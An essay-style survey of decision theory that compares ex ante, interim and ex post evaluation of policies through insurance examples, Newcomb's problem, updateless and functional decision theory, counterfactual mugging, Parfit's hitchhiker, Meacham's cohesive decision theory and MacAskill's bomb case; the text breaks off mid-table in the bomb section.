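# Ex ante and ex post evaluation of decision policies: improbable branches and Pascal's mugging

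## Judging a plan before and after the facts are known

In decision theory, a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation an agent might face. One can judge a policy in advance, by how well it does on average across everything that could happen, or wait until the agent has to act and judge the prescribed act by what the agent then knows. The two methods usually favour the same conduct. They conflict in certain thought experiments, most of which involve a being that can forecast what people will do, and they conflict most when the agent is in a situation that was almost certain never to arise. Some writers hold that the agent should still follow the policy. Others reply that a good policy is no reason to do something plainly harmful now.

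The dispute also bears on Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about very small probabilities in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward in exchange for a small sum. Even if the promise is almost certainly false, it can dominate the agent's expected value calculation. Whether the agent should trust that calculation depends on which other improbable possibilities it includes.

Suppose a woman's house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. Full insurance costs $300, and losing the house uninsured would hurt her as much as losing $500,000 of ordinary spending money. (The dollar figures stand in for *utility*, decision theorists' term for a measure of how much an outcome matters to the agent.) The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Without insurance, her expected loss is $500,000 divided by 1,000, or $500.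 With insurance, she loses $300 whatever happens, so she buys it. The house doesn't burn down, and she ends the year $300 poorer than if she hadn't bought insurance, but hardly anyone would conclude that she chose badly.

Now suppose she can read a surveyor's report on the wiring before she decides. Half the houses like hers have old wiring, and 19 in 10,000 of those burn down in a year, compared with 1 in 10,000 of those with new wiring. Her *prior* is the set of probabilities she holds before she opens the report. It covers four *branches*, or ways events could go: old wiring and a fire (0.00095), old wiring and no fire (0.49905), new wiring and a fire (0.00005), and new wiring and no fire (0.49995). If the report shows that the wiring is old, she *updates* by ruling out both branches with new wiring and scaling up the other two, here by doubling them, so that they sum to 1. The chance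 of a fire rises to 0.0019. Her policy has to cover both possible reports, for instance "buy if the wiring is old, otherwise don't".

She can assess her conduct from three standpoints. *Ex ante* evaluation assesses the whole policy before the report, across all four branches. *Interim* evaluation assesses the single act of buying or not buying, after the report but before the year ends, using the updated probabilities. *Ex post* evaluation takes place on New Year's Eve, when she knows which branch is actual and what each choice yields there. The essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes ex ante from "ex interim" expected utility in the same way. Many writers in this debate, however, use only two labels and call the interim standpoint "ex post". This is understandable because the two standpoints coincide whenever the agent's observation leaves nothing uncertain, as in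 several of the puzzle cases.

### When the two verdicts agree

Write π for a policy and w for a fully specified branch, also called a world. The ex ante value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over all worlds w,

where P(w) is the prior probability of the world and U(w, π) is the payoff there to an agent who follows π.

Suppose that the agent makes one observation in each world, and call it o. Suppose also that the payoff in a world depends only on the act that the policy assigns to the observation the agent makes there, and that the policy has no influence on the prior probabilities. The payoff then has the form u(w, π(o)). Next, sort the worlds into groups, one group for each observation. By the definition of conditional probability, P(w) equals P(o) × P(w | o), so the factor P(o) comes out in front of each group:

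V(π) = Σ P(o) × [ Σ P(w | o) × u(w, π(o)) ],

with the outer sum over observations and the inner sum over the worlds where the agent makes that observation. The square bracket is the interim expected value of the act π(o). Each bracket contains one entry of the policy and no other, so changing what the agent does after one observation leaves every other bracket as it was. The factor P(o) is a positive constant, which can shrink a bracket but can't change which act makes it largest. The policy with the highest total is therefore the one that updates on each observation and picks the best act there.

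The insurance case has two brackets, one for each possible report. If the report finds old wiring, going without cover has an expected cost of $950, so she should buy it for $300. If it finds new wiring, the expected cost of going without is $50, so she should not buy. Before she reads the report, this decision policy has an expected cost of $175, compared with $300 for always buying and $500 for never buying.

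The proof has a consequence for improbable branches. If an observation had a prior probability of one in a trillion, its bracket contributes next to nothing to the total, yet the best act inside the bracket is the same as the interim best. Improbability alone never sets the two standpoints against each other. (At a probability of exactly zero the ex ante sum doesn't care what the agent does, and only the interim standpoint has anything to offer.)

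Wei Dai gave an example of this agreement in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that launched one of the theories discussed below. Balls are drawn one by one from an urn holding five red and five white, and before each draw an agent must state the probability of red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The agent never explicitly updates. It chooses the rule from past draws to predictions that has the highest average score over all possible orders of the draws. With r red balls among n remaining, the average score for stating p is (r/n) log p + (1 − r/n) log(1 − p), which is highest at p = r/n. So the best rule starts at 1/2, moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red or 5/9 if it is white, and continues to give the same probabilities as a Bayesian would. Each of the ten predictions can be optimised separately, because the scores add up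 and no prediction affects the score of another.

Economists call this agreement dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff define it as the requirement that updated preferences respect the choices the agent made ex ante for each contingency, and they call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms about preference and proved how they relate to dynamic consistency. Galanis states a companion condition, consequentialism, which requires that preferences after an observation not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not occur. An agent with separate brackets can satisfy both conditions at once.

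### The sandwich objection

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a short example that seems to refute ex ante evaluation. He was responding to Abram Demski, who works on the theories MacAskill was criticising and had suggested that they do well when judged by expected utility under the prior for the decision problem at hand. MacAskill imagines choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he prefers avocado, but he has since tasted both, and the evidence is that he prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility under his prior, but he should plainly eat the hummus.

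Demski answered in a comment below the published note that the prior is used to rank policies, and that a policy may respond to evidence. Liking hummus and liking avocado are separate states of information, so one possible policy is "take whichever you turn out to like". This policy ranks above "take avocado no matter what" even under the prior that favours avocado.

For example, suppose there is a prior chance of 70 per cent that he likes avocado better, and that the sandwich he likes better is worth 10 and the other is worth 4. Always taking avocado then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and always taking hummus has an expected value of 5.8. Taking whichever tasted better is worth 10, so it is the best policy ex ante. It also gives the right sandwich to a man who has found that he likes hummus better, because it assigns him hummus.

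This seems to answer the counterexample completely. MacAskill's argument works against a rule that compares bare acts under the prior, as though the agent had to order before tasting anything, but defenders of ex ante evaluation don't hold that rule. The answer doesn't address his other complaint, that the prior is not a compelling standard. Demski also grants that choosing the best policy is equivalent to updating in the sandwich case but not in every case. The exceptions are the problems in which the proof above fails.

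### When one branch pays for conduct in another

The proof required the payoff in each world to depend only on what the agent does there. A small change to the insurance story violates that condition. Suppose the insurer sets its price before the survey and can perfectly forecast what each customer would do after either report. Because it dislikes customers who buy only when their wiring is bad, it quotes $300 to anyone who would buy after either report and $900 to everyone else. The expected costs under the prior are now as follows.

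| Policy | Price always $300 | Price set by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Buy after either report | $300 | $300 |
| Buy only if the wiring is old | $175 | $475 |
| Buy only if the wiring is new | $625 | $925 |
| Never buy | $500 | $500 |

Ex ante, her best policy is now to buy after either report. Suppose she holds this policy, receives the $300 quote, and then reads that her wiring is new. Nothing she does now will change the quote. Cover costs $300 and removes a risk worth $50, so interim evaluation favours declining. But if she is someone who would decline here, the insurer will have foreseen it and quoted $900, and she will pay that higher price if her wiring turns out to be old.

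In the formula, her act after a good report now appears in two brackets. It costs her $250 in the branch with new wiring and saves her $600 in the branch with old wiring. Each branch has a probability of one half, so the policy of always buying is better by $175 in expectation. In general, accepting a loss after observation o is worthwhile ex ante if P(o) × loss is smaller than P(o′) × gain, where o′ is the observation in the branch where the gain occurs.

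The condition also explains why improbable branches produce the sharpest conflicts between ex ante and ex post evaluation. When P(o) is tiny, its product with the loss in o can be small even if the loss is terrible. A policy can then score well ex ante despite prescribing something terrible in o to get a modest saving nearly everywhere else. MacAskill's example of a bomb in a box has this structure. Counterfactual mugging does too, though with even odds. An agent who has lost a coin toss must decide whether to pay, given that a predictor would have rewarded a payer if the coin had landed the other way.

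The homeowner's tastes are the same in both evaluations. By contrast, people who prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are far off, but take the smaller one as it comes near, depart from their earlier plans because how much they care about delay has changed. The homeowner has instead ruled out the branch that her act would have helped, and she can no longer satisfy both of the economists' conditions. If she buys, she violates consequentialism by acting on an event that did not occur. If she declines, she violates dynamic consistency by abandoning the plan that was best ex ante.

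### Four decision theories

The decision theories applied to these cases differ on what depends on a choice. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a version in which an agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing otherwise.

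Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected value of their causal effects. Since no act can now change what is in box B, a follower of CDT takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than she would have by taking only box B, whatever that box contains.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the expected value of the outcome conditional on the act, so it counts correlations as well as effects. Taking only box B is strong evidence that it is full. The expected value of doing so is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both boxes, so a follower of EDT takes only box B and leaves the $1,000 behind.

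An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, chooses the policy with the highest expected value under the prior and then does what that policy prescribes in its present situation. Such an agent also takes only box B, because an agent with that policy finds the box full 99 times in 100.

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and chooses the output that would be best given that the same output appears wherever someone runs or models that function. In Newcomb's problem, she takes only box B because the predictor's model computes her decision function. She ignores correlations that come only from a shared bodily cause, such as a lesion that makes people both smoke and fall ill.

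CDT and EDT, as usually stated, are interim theories. They rank the acts now available to the agent by the agent's current beliefs, and within that standpoint they disagree about causes and correlations. UDT is ex ante by definition. FDT is harder to classify. MacAskill complains that he can't tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares mean to assess acts, agents, decision procedures or the outputs of procedures, and he finds several different standards of success in their paper. In one passage he quotes, an FDT agent accepts low utility in the world that matches her actual observations, which is effectively ex ante reasoning. Demski reads FDT as an umbrella term and regards UDT as the clearer statement of what matters in it.

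UDT has changed since 2009, and the reason shows why it has to evaluate whole policies. In Dai's original version, the agent receives an input and chooses the best output for that input, without discarding the worlds that the input rules out. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on the discussion site LessWrong describes a case where this goes wrong. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Choosing $20 whichever way the coin lands earns $20, choosing $10 both ways earns $10, and choosing differently after heads and tails earns nothing. An agent that has seen heads, and expects its counterpart to answer $10 after tails, does best to answer $10 too. The counterpart can reason the same way, so both settle for $10 even though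 each has taken the other branch into account.

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, picks the entire mapping from inputs to outputs in one step and then looks up the entry for the input received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets this out formally. For each mapping f the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over possible histories E,

where M(f, E) is the probability that history E unfolds if the agent implements f. This is the earlier formula for V(π) in a more general dress, since the policy may now affect how probable each history is as well as what it pays. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition", and it stands in for something that nobody had worked out: how an agent should assign probabilities to the logical consequences of its own choice.

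### The one-player game tree

Much of the argument is easier to follow on a one-player game tree, a diagram from game theory that starts from a single point. At some points chance selects the next branch, with fixed probabilities. At others the player selects it. Every path ends in a payoff. Points that the player can't tell apart form an *information set*, and the player has to make the same choice at all of them. A strategy specifies a choice for every information set, so it is the same thing as a policy.

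Ex ante evaluation means computing the average payoff of each complete strategy from the start of the tree and choosing the strategy with the highest. Interim evaluation means finding the best continuation at each point of choice. In the insurance tree with a fixed price, the homeowner can work backwards from the last choices and arrive at the strategy that also has the highest average payoff from the start.

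A forecast enters the tree as an extra point, where the insurer runs through what the customer would do on reading a good report. That imagined choice and the real one belong to a single information set, because her decision procedure gives the same answer in both places. From the start of the tree, a strategy's answer at that set counts once for the price it leads the insurer to quote and once for its direct result. A customer who takes herself to be at the real choice counts only the direct result. (She might instead wonder whether she is the simulated customer. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who give some probability to that possibility can reach the updateless answer by way of CDT or EDT.)

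Demski argues that within this model, the claim that UDT "gets the most utility" has a well-defined meaning, which is that UDT follows the strategy with the highest expected value under the prior. CDT requires the strategy to be optimal from every later point onward as well, but UDT does not. He concedes that the model doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic.

Game theorists call the corresponding requirement *subgame perfection*, and they use it to dismiss threats that nobody would want to carry out. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of Alice, who warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, revenge would only add to her loss. Suppose that she loses 20 from a theft and another 50 from taking revenge, and that Bob steals with probability 0.9 from people who let thefts go and 0.05 from people who don't. Her expected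 loss is 18 if she lets thefts go and 0.05 × 70, or 3.5, if she is committed to revenge. The commitment lowers her expected loss as long as it brings the chance of theft below about 26 per cent. Above that figure, letting thefts go is better ex ante too. The case for revenge therefore depends on an estimate of how Bob responds to her disposition.

Alice or the homeowner can keep interim evaluation and still get the ex ante benefit by binding herself in advance. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, distinguishes plans that an agent could rationally choose, if whole plans were the options, from plans that she could rationally carry out at each choice point. The plan to buy after either report is rational to choose, but an interim reasoner who has received a good report could not rationally carry it out. A contract signed before the forecast would bind her to buy either way.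 *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* uses this point to defend interim evaluation. It argues that an agent should take the best available act, and should make a commitment when one is available and useful. If she never had the chance to commit, she has no reason to act as though she had, since the branch that would have benefited does not exist.

MacAskill denies that a good policy and a good act have to match. He favours a version of CDT that applies to anything one might evaluate, on which it can be right to be a certain sort of person even though an act typical of that person is wrong. Demski objects that CDT and EDT then recommend their own replacement, because an agent who follows either would in many problems choose to run a different procedure later on. The objection has some force, but an agent who wishes it had been bound does not obviously have a reason to act as if it were.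 The 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* attributes that reason to something like cooperation with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory.

How much weight an agent should give the ex ante advantage may depend on who receives it. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski separates problems where following the earlier plan benefits the agent who is deciding from problems where it benefits only versions of her in branches she has already ruled out. The homeowner with new wiring faces the second kind of problem, because her $250 lowers the premium only for the version of her whose wiring turned out to be old. Demski adds that in cases like hers, the claim that the plan has a higher expected value depends entirely on one's prior.

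## Paying for a coin toss already lost

Keeping to an earlier plan is easiest to defend when the person who bears the cost also gets the benefit. Derek Parfit gave the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver is a stranger. He has no money on him, but he promises her a large reward if she drives him home. He knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and that paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. The stranger knows it too, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. He spends the night in the desert, though he would have got a lift if he had been disposed to keep costly promises.

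He might try to escape by deciding, there and then, to pay. Parfit answers that nobody can decide to do something they know they won't do. If he can make this decision, he must believe that he won't always put his own interests first.

Decision theorists now usually discuss a harsher version called "Parfit's hitchhiker". The traveller is dying of thirst, and the driver is a perfectly selfish man who is very good at reading faces. He will rescue her only if he predicts that she will pay him when they reach town. (*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI researchers, makes the psychologist Paul Ekman the driver.) Suppose that she values her life at $1,000,000, that he wants $1,000, and that he predicts correctly with probability q. Her expected value is q × $999,000 if she would pay and (1 − q) × $1,000,000 if she would refuse. Being someone who would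 pay is better when q exceeds about 0.50025, so the driver only has to predict very slightly better than chance.

According to the Alignment Forum, followers of CDT and EDT still die in the desert because they cannot honestly say that they will pay. A CDT agent foresees that once she is in town, she will reason that nothing she does can put her back in the desert. An EDT agent will already know in town that the driver rescued her, so paying would give her no further good news about the rescue. A UDT agent survives because she can honestly say that she will pay.

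### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents a case with no rescue. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what people would do, comes to someone and tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she is someone who would pay the $100 after tails. Nothing else in her life depends on what she does now.

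Before the toss, the two policies have these expected values:

Pay after tails: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse after tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

After the toss, she loses $100 if she pays and nothing if she refuses. Interim and ex post evaluation give the same result because no uncertainty remains.

The conflict does not yet depend on improbable branches, since an agent who hears Omega's request is in a branch as likely as the other. The policy of paying has a positive expected value because its expected cost is $50 and its expected gain is $5,000. If the coin landed tails 99 times in 100, the expected value would still be slightly positive, with a cost of $99 and a gain of $100, but nearly everyone who followed the policy would lose money.

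Nesov adds conditions to rule out easy answers. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, so she had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. Omega will never come back. The coin is also deterministic, so even if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, it lands tails in practically all parallel worlds. Readers who accept that interpretation therefore can't hope to enrich a version of themselves in another world by paying.

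A follower of UDT pays the $100. According to LessWrong's entry on the case, followers of CDT and EDT both keep it, although the two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. Paying can't cause the agent to receive anything, and since she knows the coin landed tails, it isn't evidence that she will receive anything either.

An interim reasoner might still pay if she suspected that she was a simulation Omega had run, after the coin landed heads, to find out what she would do. If she cares about the real person's winnings and assigns this possibility probability c, paying has an expected gain of c × $10,000 and an expected cost of (1 − c) × $100, so she should pay if c is greater than 1/101. But this is an ordinary bet about where she is, not a reason to act on behalf of a branch she has ruled out. This reason to pay also disappears if Omega can predict her choice without creating anyone who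 wonders whether she is real.

### Wishing one had committed

According to LessWrong, people generally agree that someone who can commit before the toss to paying should do so. For example, she could sign a contract under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses to pay Omega. After tails, even an interim reasoner would then pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000.

Some people think the same reasoning applies to an agent who had no warning. A commenter on Nesov's post asks readers to imagine that Omega appears and apologises, saying it would have given them $10,000, but it simulated asking them for $100 and they refused. Anyone who heard this would wish to have been the sort of person who pays. The commenter argues that, because heads and tails are equally likely, one should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when Omega asks.

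Another commenter objected that heads and tails are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed. The last step is also doubtful. Twenty-five years earlier, Parfit had attacked a general form of it, the claim that if it is rational to give oneself a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on the motive can't be irrational. He imagines an armed robber who threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. If he opens it, the robber will probably kill them all to get rid of the witnesses. So Parfit swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and begs the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats don't work on a man in this state, so the robber's best option is to leave. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is still there, but what Parfit does under its influence is still irrational,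 which is why he calls the case one of "rational irrationality".

Because a person facing Omega is sane, Parfit's example of Kate may be a fairer comparison. Kate is a writer who cares so much about her books that she sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed. If she cared less, her work would bore her and she would be even unhappier. Assuming that happiness is what matters to her, she is right to keep the desire, but she acts irrationally whenever she overworks. She thinks the desire is worth these lapses. Someone who pays Omega could say the same about her disposition and the lost $100, but she would then be defending her character and conceding that the payment itself was a mistake. By this standard, even the hitchhiker's payment is a mistake, although it was rational for her to become someone who would make it.

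Paying is much easier to justify if Omega keeps coming back. If paying today leads Omega to expect payment next time, the agent spends $100 on a prospect with an expected value of $4,950, so even a follower of CDT can have a reason to pay. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most people would say yes if Omega regularly went round asking such questions. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case in 2007, which he credited to Josh von Korff. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god every day, and the god rewards travellers who would have given to a beggar. Giving looks sensible in that case because the meetings recur daily, whereas Nesov's agent will never see Omega again.

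A more everyday example in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* has the same difficulty. Two lottery tickets remain, one of them worth $10,000. While a woman is out, her neighbour Bob spends $100 to buy one for her, picks the wrong one and asks her for the $100. Some commenters said they would repay him. Others pointed out that by repaying Bob they would be investing in a friendship and encouraging him to take similar chances for them in the future. Bob, unlike Omega, has also lost his own money.

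### Rewards on either side of the coin

In a variant called the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, the agent can receive the reward in the same branch in which she is asked to pay. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. LessWrong credits the variant to Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it, who arrived at it independently.

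| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead whichever way the coin lands, while someone who never pays gets nothing. This comparison doesn't require averaging over branches or caring about a version of oneself who doesn't exist. The name comes from the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Here the players are the agent after heads and the agent after tails. Each saves $100 by refusing, whatever the other would have done, but if both refuse, neither gets the $10,000.

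This is a good objection to the view that an agent should ignore what she would have done in branches she has ruled out, but it doesn't show that she should pay in Nesov's case. An agent who refuses there can pay in the symmetric version for purely selfish reasons. She is likely to reason the same way after heads as after tails, so if she pays now, she would almost certainly have paid after the other result too, and Omega will have predicted this. Paying $100 is therefore linked to $10,000 that she will actually receive, much as taking one box in Newcomb's problem is linked to finding it full. In Nesov's case, paying after tails isn't linked to any money she will receive.

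One could try to break the link between the two decisions by having Omega ask for $200 after tails but only $100 after heads. The decisions then differ, so the agent can't just assume that they go together, and she has more reason to think about her policy as a whole. Always paying still leaves her at least $9,800 ahead. But she still receives the reward in the branch she is in, which never happens in Nesov's problem.

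Another argument for paying answers a different complaint, that $4,950 is only an average and nobody ever receives it. Suppose that people can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. A refuser who bets X dollars on heads gains X after heads and loses X after tails. A payer can respond by betting X − 5,050 on heads, where a negative figure means a bet on tails. After heads she has

10,000 + (X − 5,050) = 4,950 + X,

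and after tails she has

−100 − (X − 5,050) = 4,950 − X.

With the right even-odds bet, the payer ends up $4,950 ahead of the refuser whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the refuser doesn't bet, for instance, the payer bets $5,050 on tails and ends up with $4,950 either way. No pair of bets could put the refuser ahead after both heads and tails, because an even-odds bet takes from one result whatever it adds to the other. The refuser's two results therefore always add up to zero, and the payer's always add up to $9,900.

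The side bet turns an average advantage into a certain one, which ought to satisfy people who distrust averages. But only someone who knows about the game before the toss can place it, and she could sign a contract instead. Nesov's agent placed no bet, so paying leaves her $100 poorer. Even an agent who bet on tails must still decide whether to pay after the coin lands tails. She has won $5,050 and would keep all of it by refusing Omega's request for $100.

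### The case for refusing

The refuser argues that she made no commitment, the coin landed tails, and nobody will receive $10,000 because she pays. She can agree that her attitude would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but she doesn't think this gives her a reason to lose money now. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs supports her refusal, since it requires an agent who is certain what each act yields to choose the one that yields most.

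An agent who refuses to pay can also appeal to a slogan usually used by the other side. Yudkowsky has argued that "rationalists should win", meaning that an agent should care about doing well rather than sticking to a particular style of reasoning. People usually cite this to support taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. According to LessWrong, Nesov suggested that it might count against paying here, because the coin didn't land heads and the agent who keeps her $100 is better off in the world that actually exists.

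The small price makes paying look more attractive than it should. If Omega asked for $9,000, the policy of paying would still be worth $500 before the toss (half of $10,000 minus half of $9,000). After losing the toss, a defender of the policy would have to give up $9,000 knowing they would get nothing in return. Many people who would happily pay $100 might hesitate to do that, although the structure of the problem is the same.

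The argument for paying may also be circular. Its defenders say that the agent should take the heads branch into account because doing so gives better results on average. But that average already counts the heads branch in full, so someone who doubts that the branch should count need not accept the argument. It seems coherent for an agent not to care about versions of herself who don't exist.

Defenders reply that the refuser is arguing in a circle too, because she assumes that only what she knows after the toss is relevant. They add that people normally choose a decision theory before they face most of the problems they will apply it to. At that point heads and tails are both still possible, and a theory that tells its followers to pay does better. This is a strong reason to adopt a policy of paying in future muggings, but a weaker reason to pay when the coin landed before the agent had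 thought about any of this, as in the situation Nesov describes.

Some of the resistance may come from a feeling that Omega is playing a trick. Scott Garrabrant prefers a card game for this reason, according to LessWrong. Player A receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it. Player B, who can predict how A plays but can't read her face after the deal, then honestly states a probability that the card is high. Suppose A loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she shows low cards and hides high ones, she loses nothing on a low card and $1 on a high one, because B can infer that a hidden card is high. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, B always says ½ and she always loses 25 cents.

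Hiding every card is therefore the better policy, even though a player holding a low card could save 25 cents by showing it. Nobody is tricking her, and poker players will recognise the value of keeping opponents guessing. If there is only one deal, though, the policy would have helped her only if she had been dealt a high card.

### Acting on a plan that nobody made

Philosophers and economists were debating whether people should stick to earlier plans well before the thought experiments about Omega. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well. Suppose a man wants to watch one episode of a television series and then go to bed, but will want a second episode once he has seen the first. If he is *myopic*, he sits down intending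 to watch one and watches two. If he is *sophisticated*, he predicts this and doesn't turn the television on, although he would have preferred one episode to none. If he is *resolute*, he watches one episode and stops because that was the plan. Similarly, a resolute hitchhiker plans to pay the driver and does so when she reaches town. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice at length in a 1990 book.

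David Gauthier defended a related but more restricted view. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier thought it irrational for an agent to carry out an intention if she expects to end up worse off than if she had never formed it. The hitchhiker passes this test, because she would be dead if she had never intended to pay. An agent who has lost Omega's coin toss fails it, because she would still have her $100 if she had never intended to pay. Alice's revenge on Bob, from the previous section, also fails once he has ignored her warning. Gauthier's test separates these cases in the same way as Demski's distinction between plans that benefit the person deciding and plans that benefit only her counterparts in other branches.

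Resolute choice, in its usual form, also requires the agent to have made a resolution beforehand. McClennen seems to have considered a wider version, based on what the agent would have resolved if she had thought about the question earlier. Nesov's agent needs something like this because she had no plan.

Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, built a theory that doesn't require one. He was responding to a 2004 case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, over two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ a unit to her, the second ¼, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which loses her 10 units. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends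 up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that Eve's reasoning was fine and that she was just unlucky to be unable to bind herself in advance to stopping after, say, the hundredth piece. Meacham calls the assumption behind this verdict the Binding Principle. On this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle because the fact that Eve would do well in a different situation, where she could bind herself, doesn't make the theory's advice in her actual situation any better. He also shows that another theory could have saved her, so this one can't be excused on the grounds that no theory could.

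He calls it *cohesive decision theory*. A comprehensive strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her current beliefs, her current values and the acts available to her. The theory ranks strategies by

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w), summed over all worlds w,

where iu(w) is the value of the world according to her initial utilities and ic(w : S) is her initial credence in that world on the supposition that she follows S. (There is a causal and an evidential way of reading the supposition, and so a causal and an evidential version of the theory.) She then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her current problem. In the notation used earlier, this is V(π) with her starting beliefs as the prior. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put the idea more simply: do what you would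 have wanted to bind yourself to do at the beginning of your life, before anyone had made any predictions.

Meacham stresses that the agent needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. Her strategy can also respond to new evidence, as the best policy in the sandwich example did. He doesn't discuss Omega's coin, but his view applies to it directly. If her initial credences treated heads and tails as equally likely in such a game, the strategy of paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than that of refusing for each game she expected to face, so she should pay.

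Some people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable according to her current beliefs, not her initial ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current beliefs, the objection assumes the standard theory he is questioning. This seems right, but it favours neither side. His best argument against the standard theory is that it leads Eve to disaster, and Eve herself suffers. But someone who refuses to pay Omega after tails finishes $100 ahead of a cohesive agent who lost the same toss, so one can agree with Meacham about Eve and still refuse to pay.

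Meacham concedes that his theory has awkward results of its own. One involves an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if he goes there. The theory evaluates strategies on the assumption that the agent will carry them out. The alcoholic's best strategy for his whole life is to go to the bar and not drink, so under the theory he should go, even though he will probably drink.

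It is also unclear whose beliefs count as initial. The credences someone happened to have as an infant seem an arbitrary place to start. Meacham prefers "ur-priors", the credences an agent ought to have if she had no evidence. The choice matters in the *logical counterfactual mugging*, a variant also described on LessWrong, in which Omega replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi, with odd for heads and even for tails. To someone who has never calculated it, the digit is as uncertain as a coin toss, and paying looks like a good policy for the usual reason. But standard probability theory assigns every mathematical truth a probability of 1, even before any evidence. If the digit is even, an agent whose initial credences follow that theory was certain of it from the start, and paying Omega was never a good plan for her.

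## The bomb in the box: a policy that fails once in a trillion trillion times

Losing $100 to Omega is a mild consequence of sticking to a policy. In MacAskill's Bomb, a case from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the consequence is a painful death, but someone who follows the policy will almost certainly never face it.

The last man in the universe stands in front of two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb. If he takes Left, the bomb will go off and he will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of him to predict which box he would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She explained in a note that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The man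 has a happy life, and he knows that he will never meet another agent or face another choice that anyone has predicted.

Because of these last details, taking Left can't earn him a reputation or influence a later prediction, which are the ordinary reasons for keeping to a policy that harms him. He also knows what each box will do to him, so interim and ex post evaluation coincide, and both CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left. If the man's decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, the predictor would have put no bomb in the Left box, and he would save $100.

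### The break-even price of a life

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for him as losing D dollars, and let e be the predictor's error rate, 10^-24. Suppose also that she was predicting what he would do if he saw a bomb in Left. (If he finds Left empty, he takes it for free.) His two policies then have the following costs.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | Predictor right (probability 1 − e) | Predictor wrong (probability e) | Expected cost |
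|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0 | D | e × D |
| Take Right | $100 | $0 | just under $100 |

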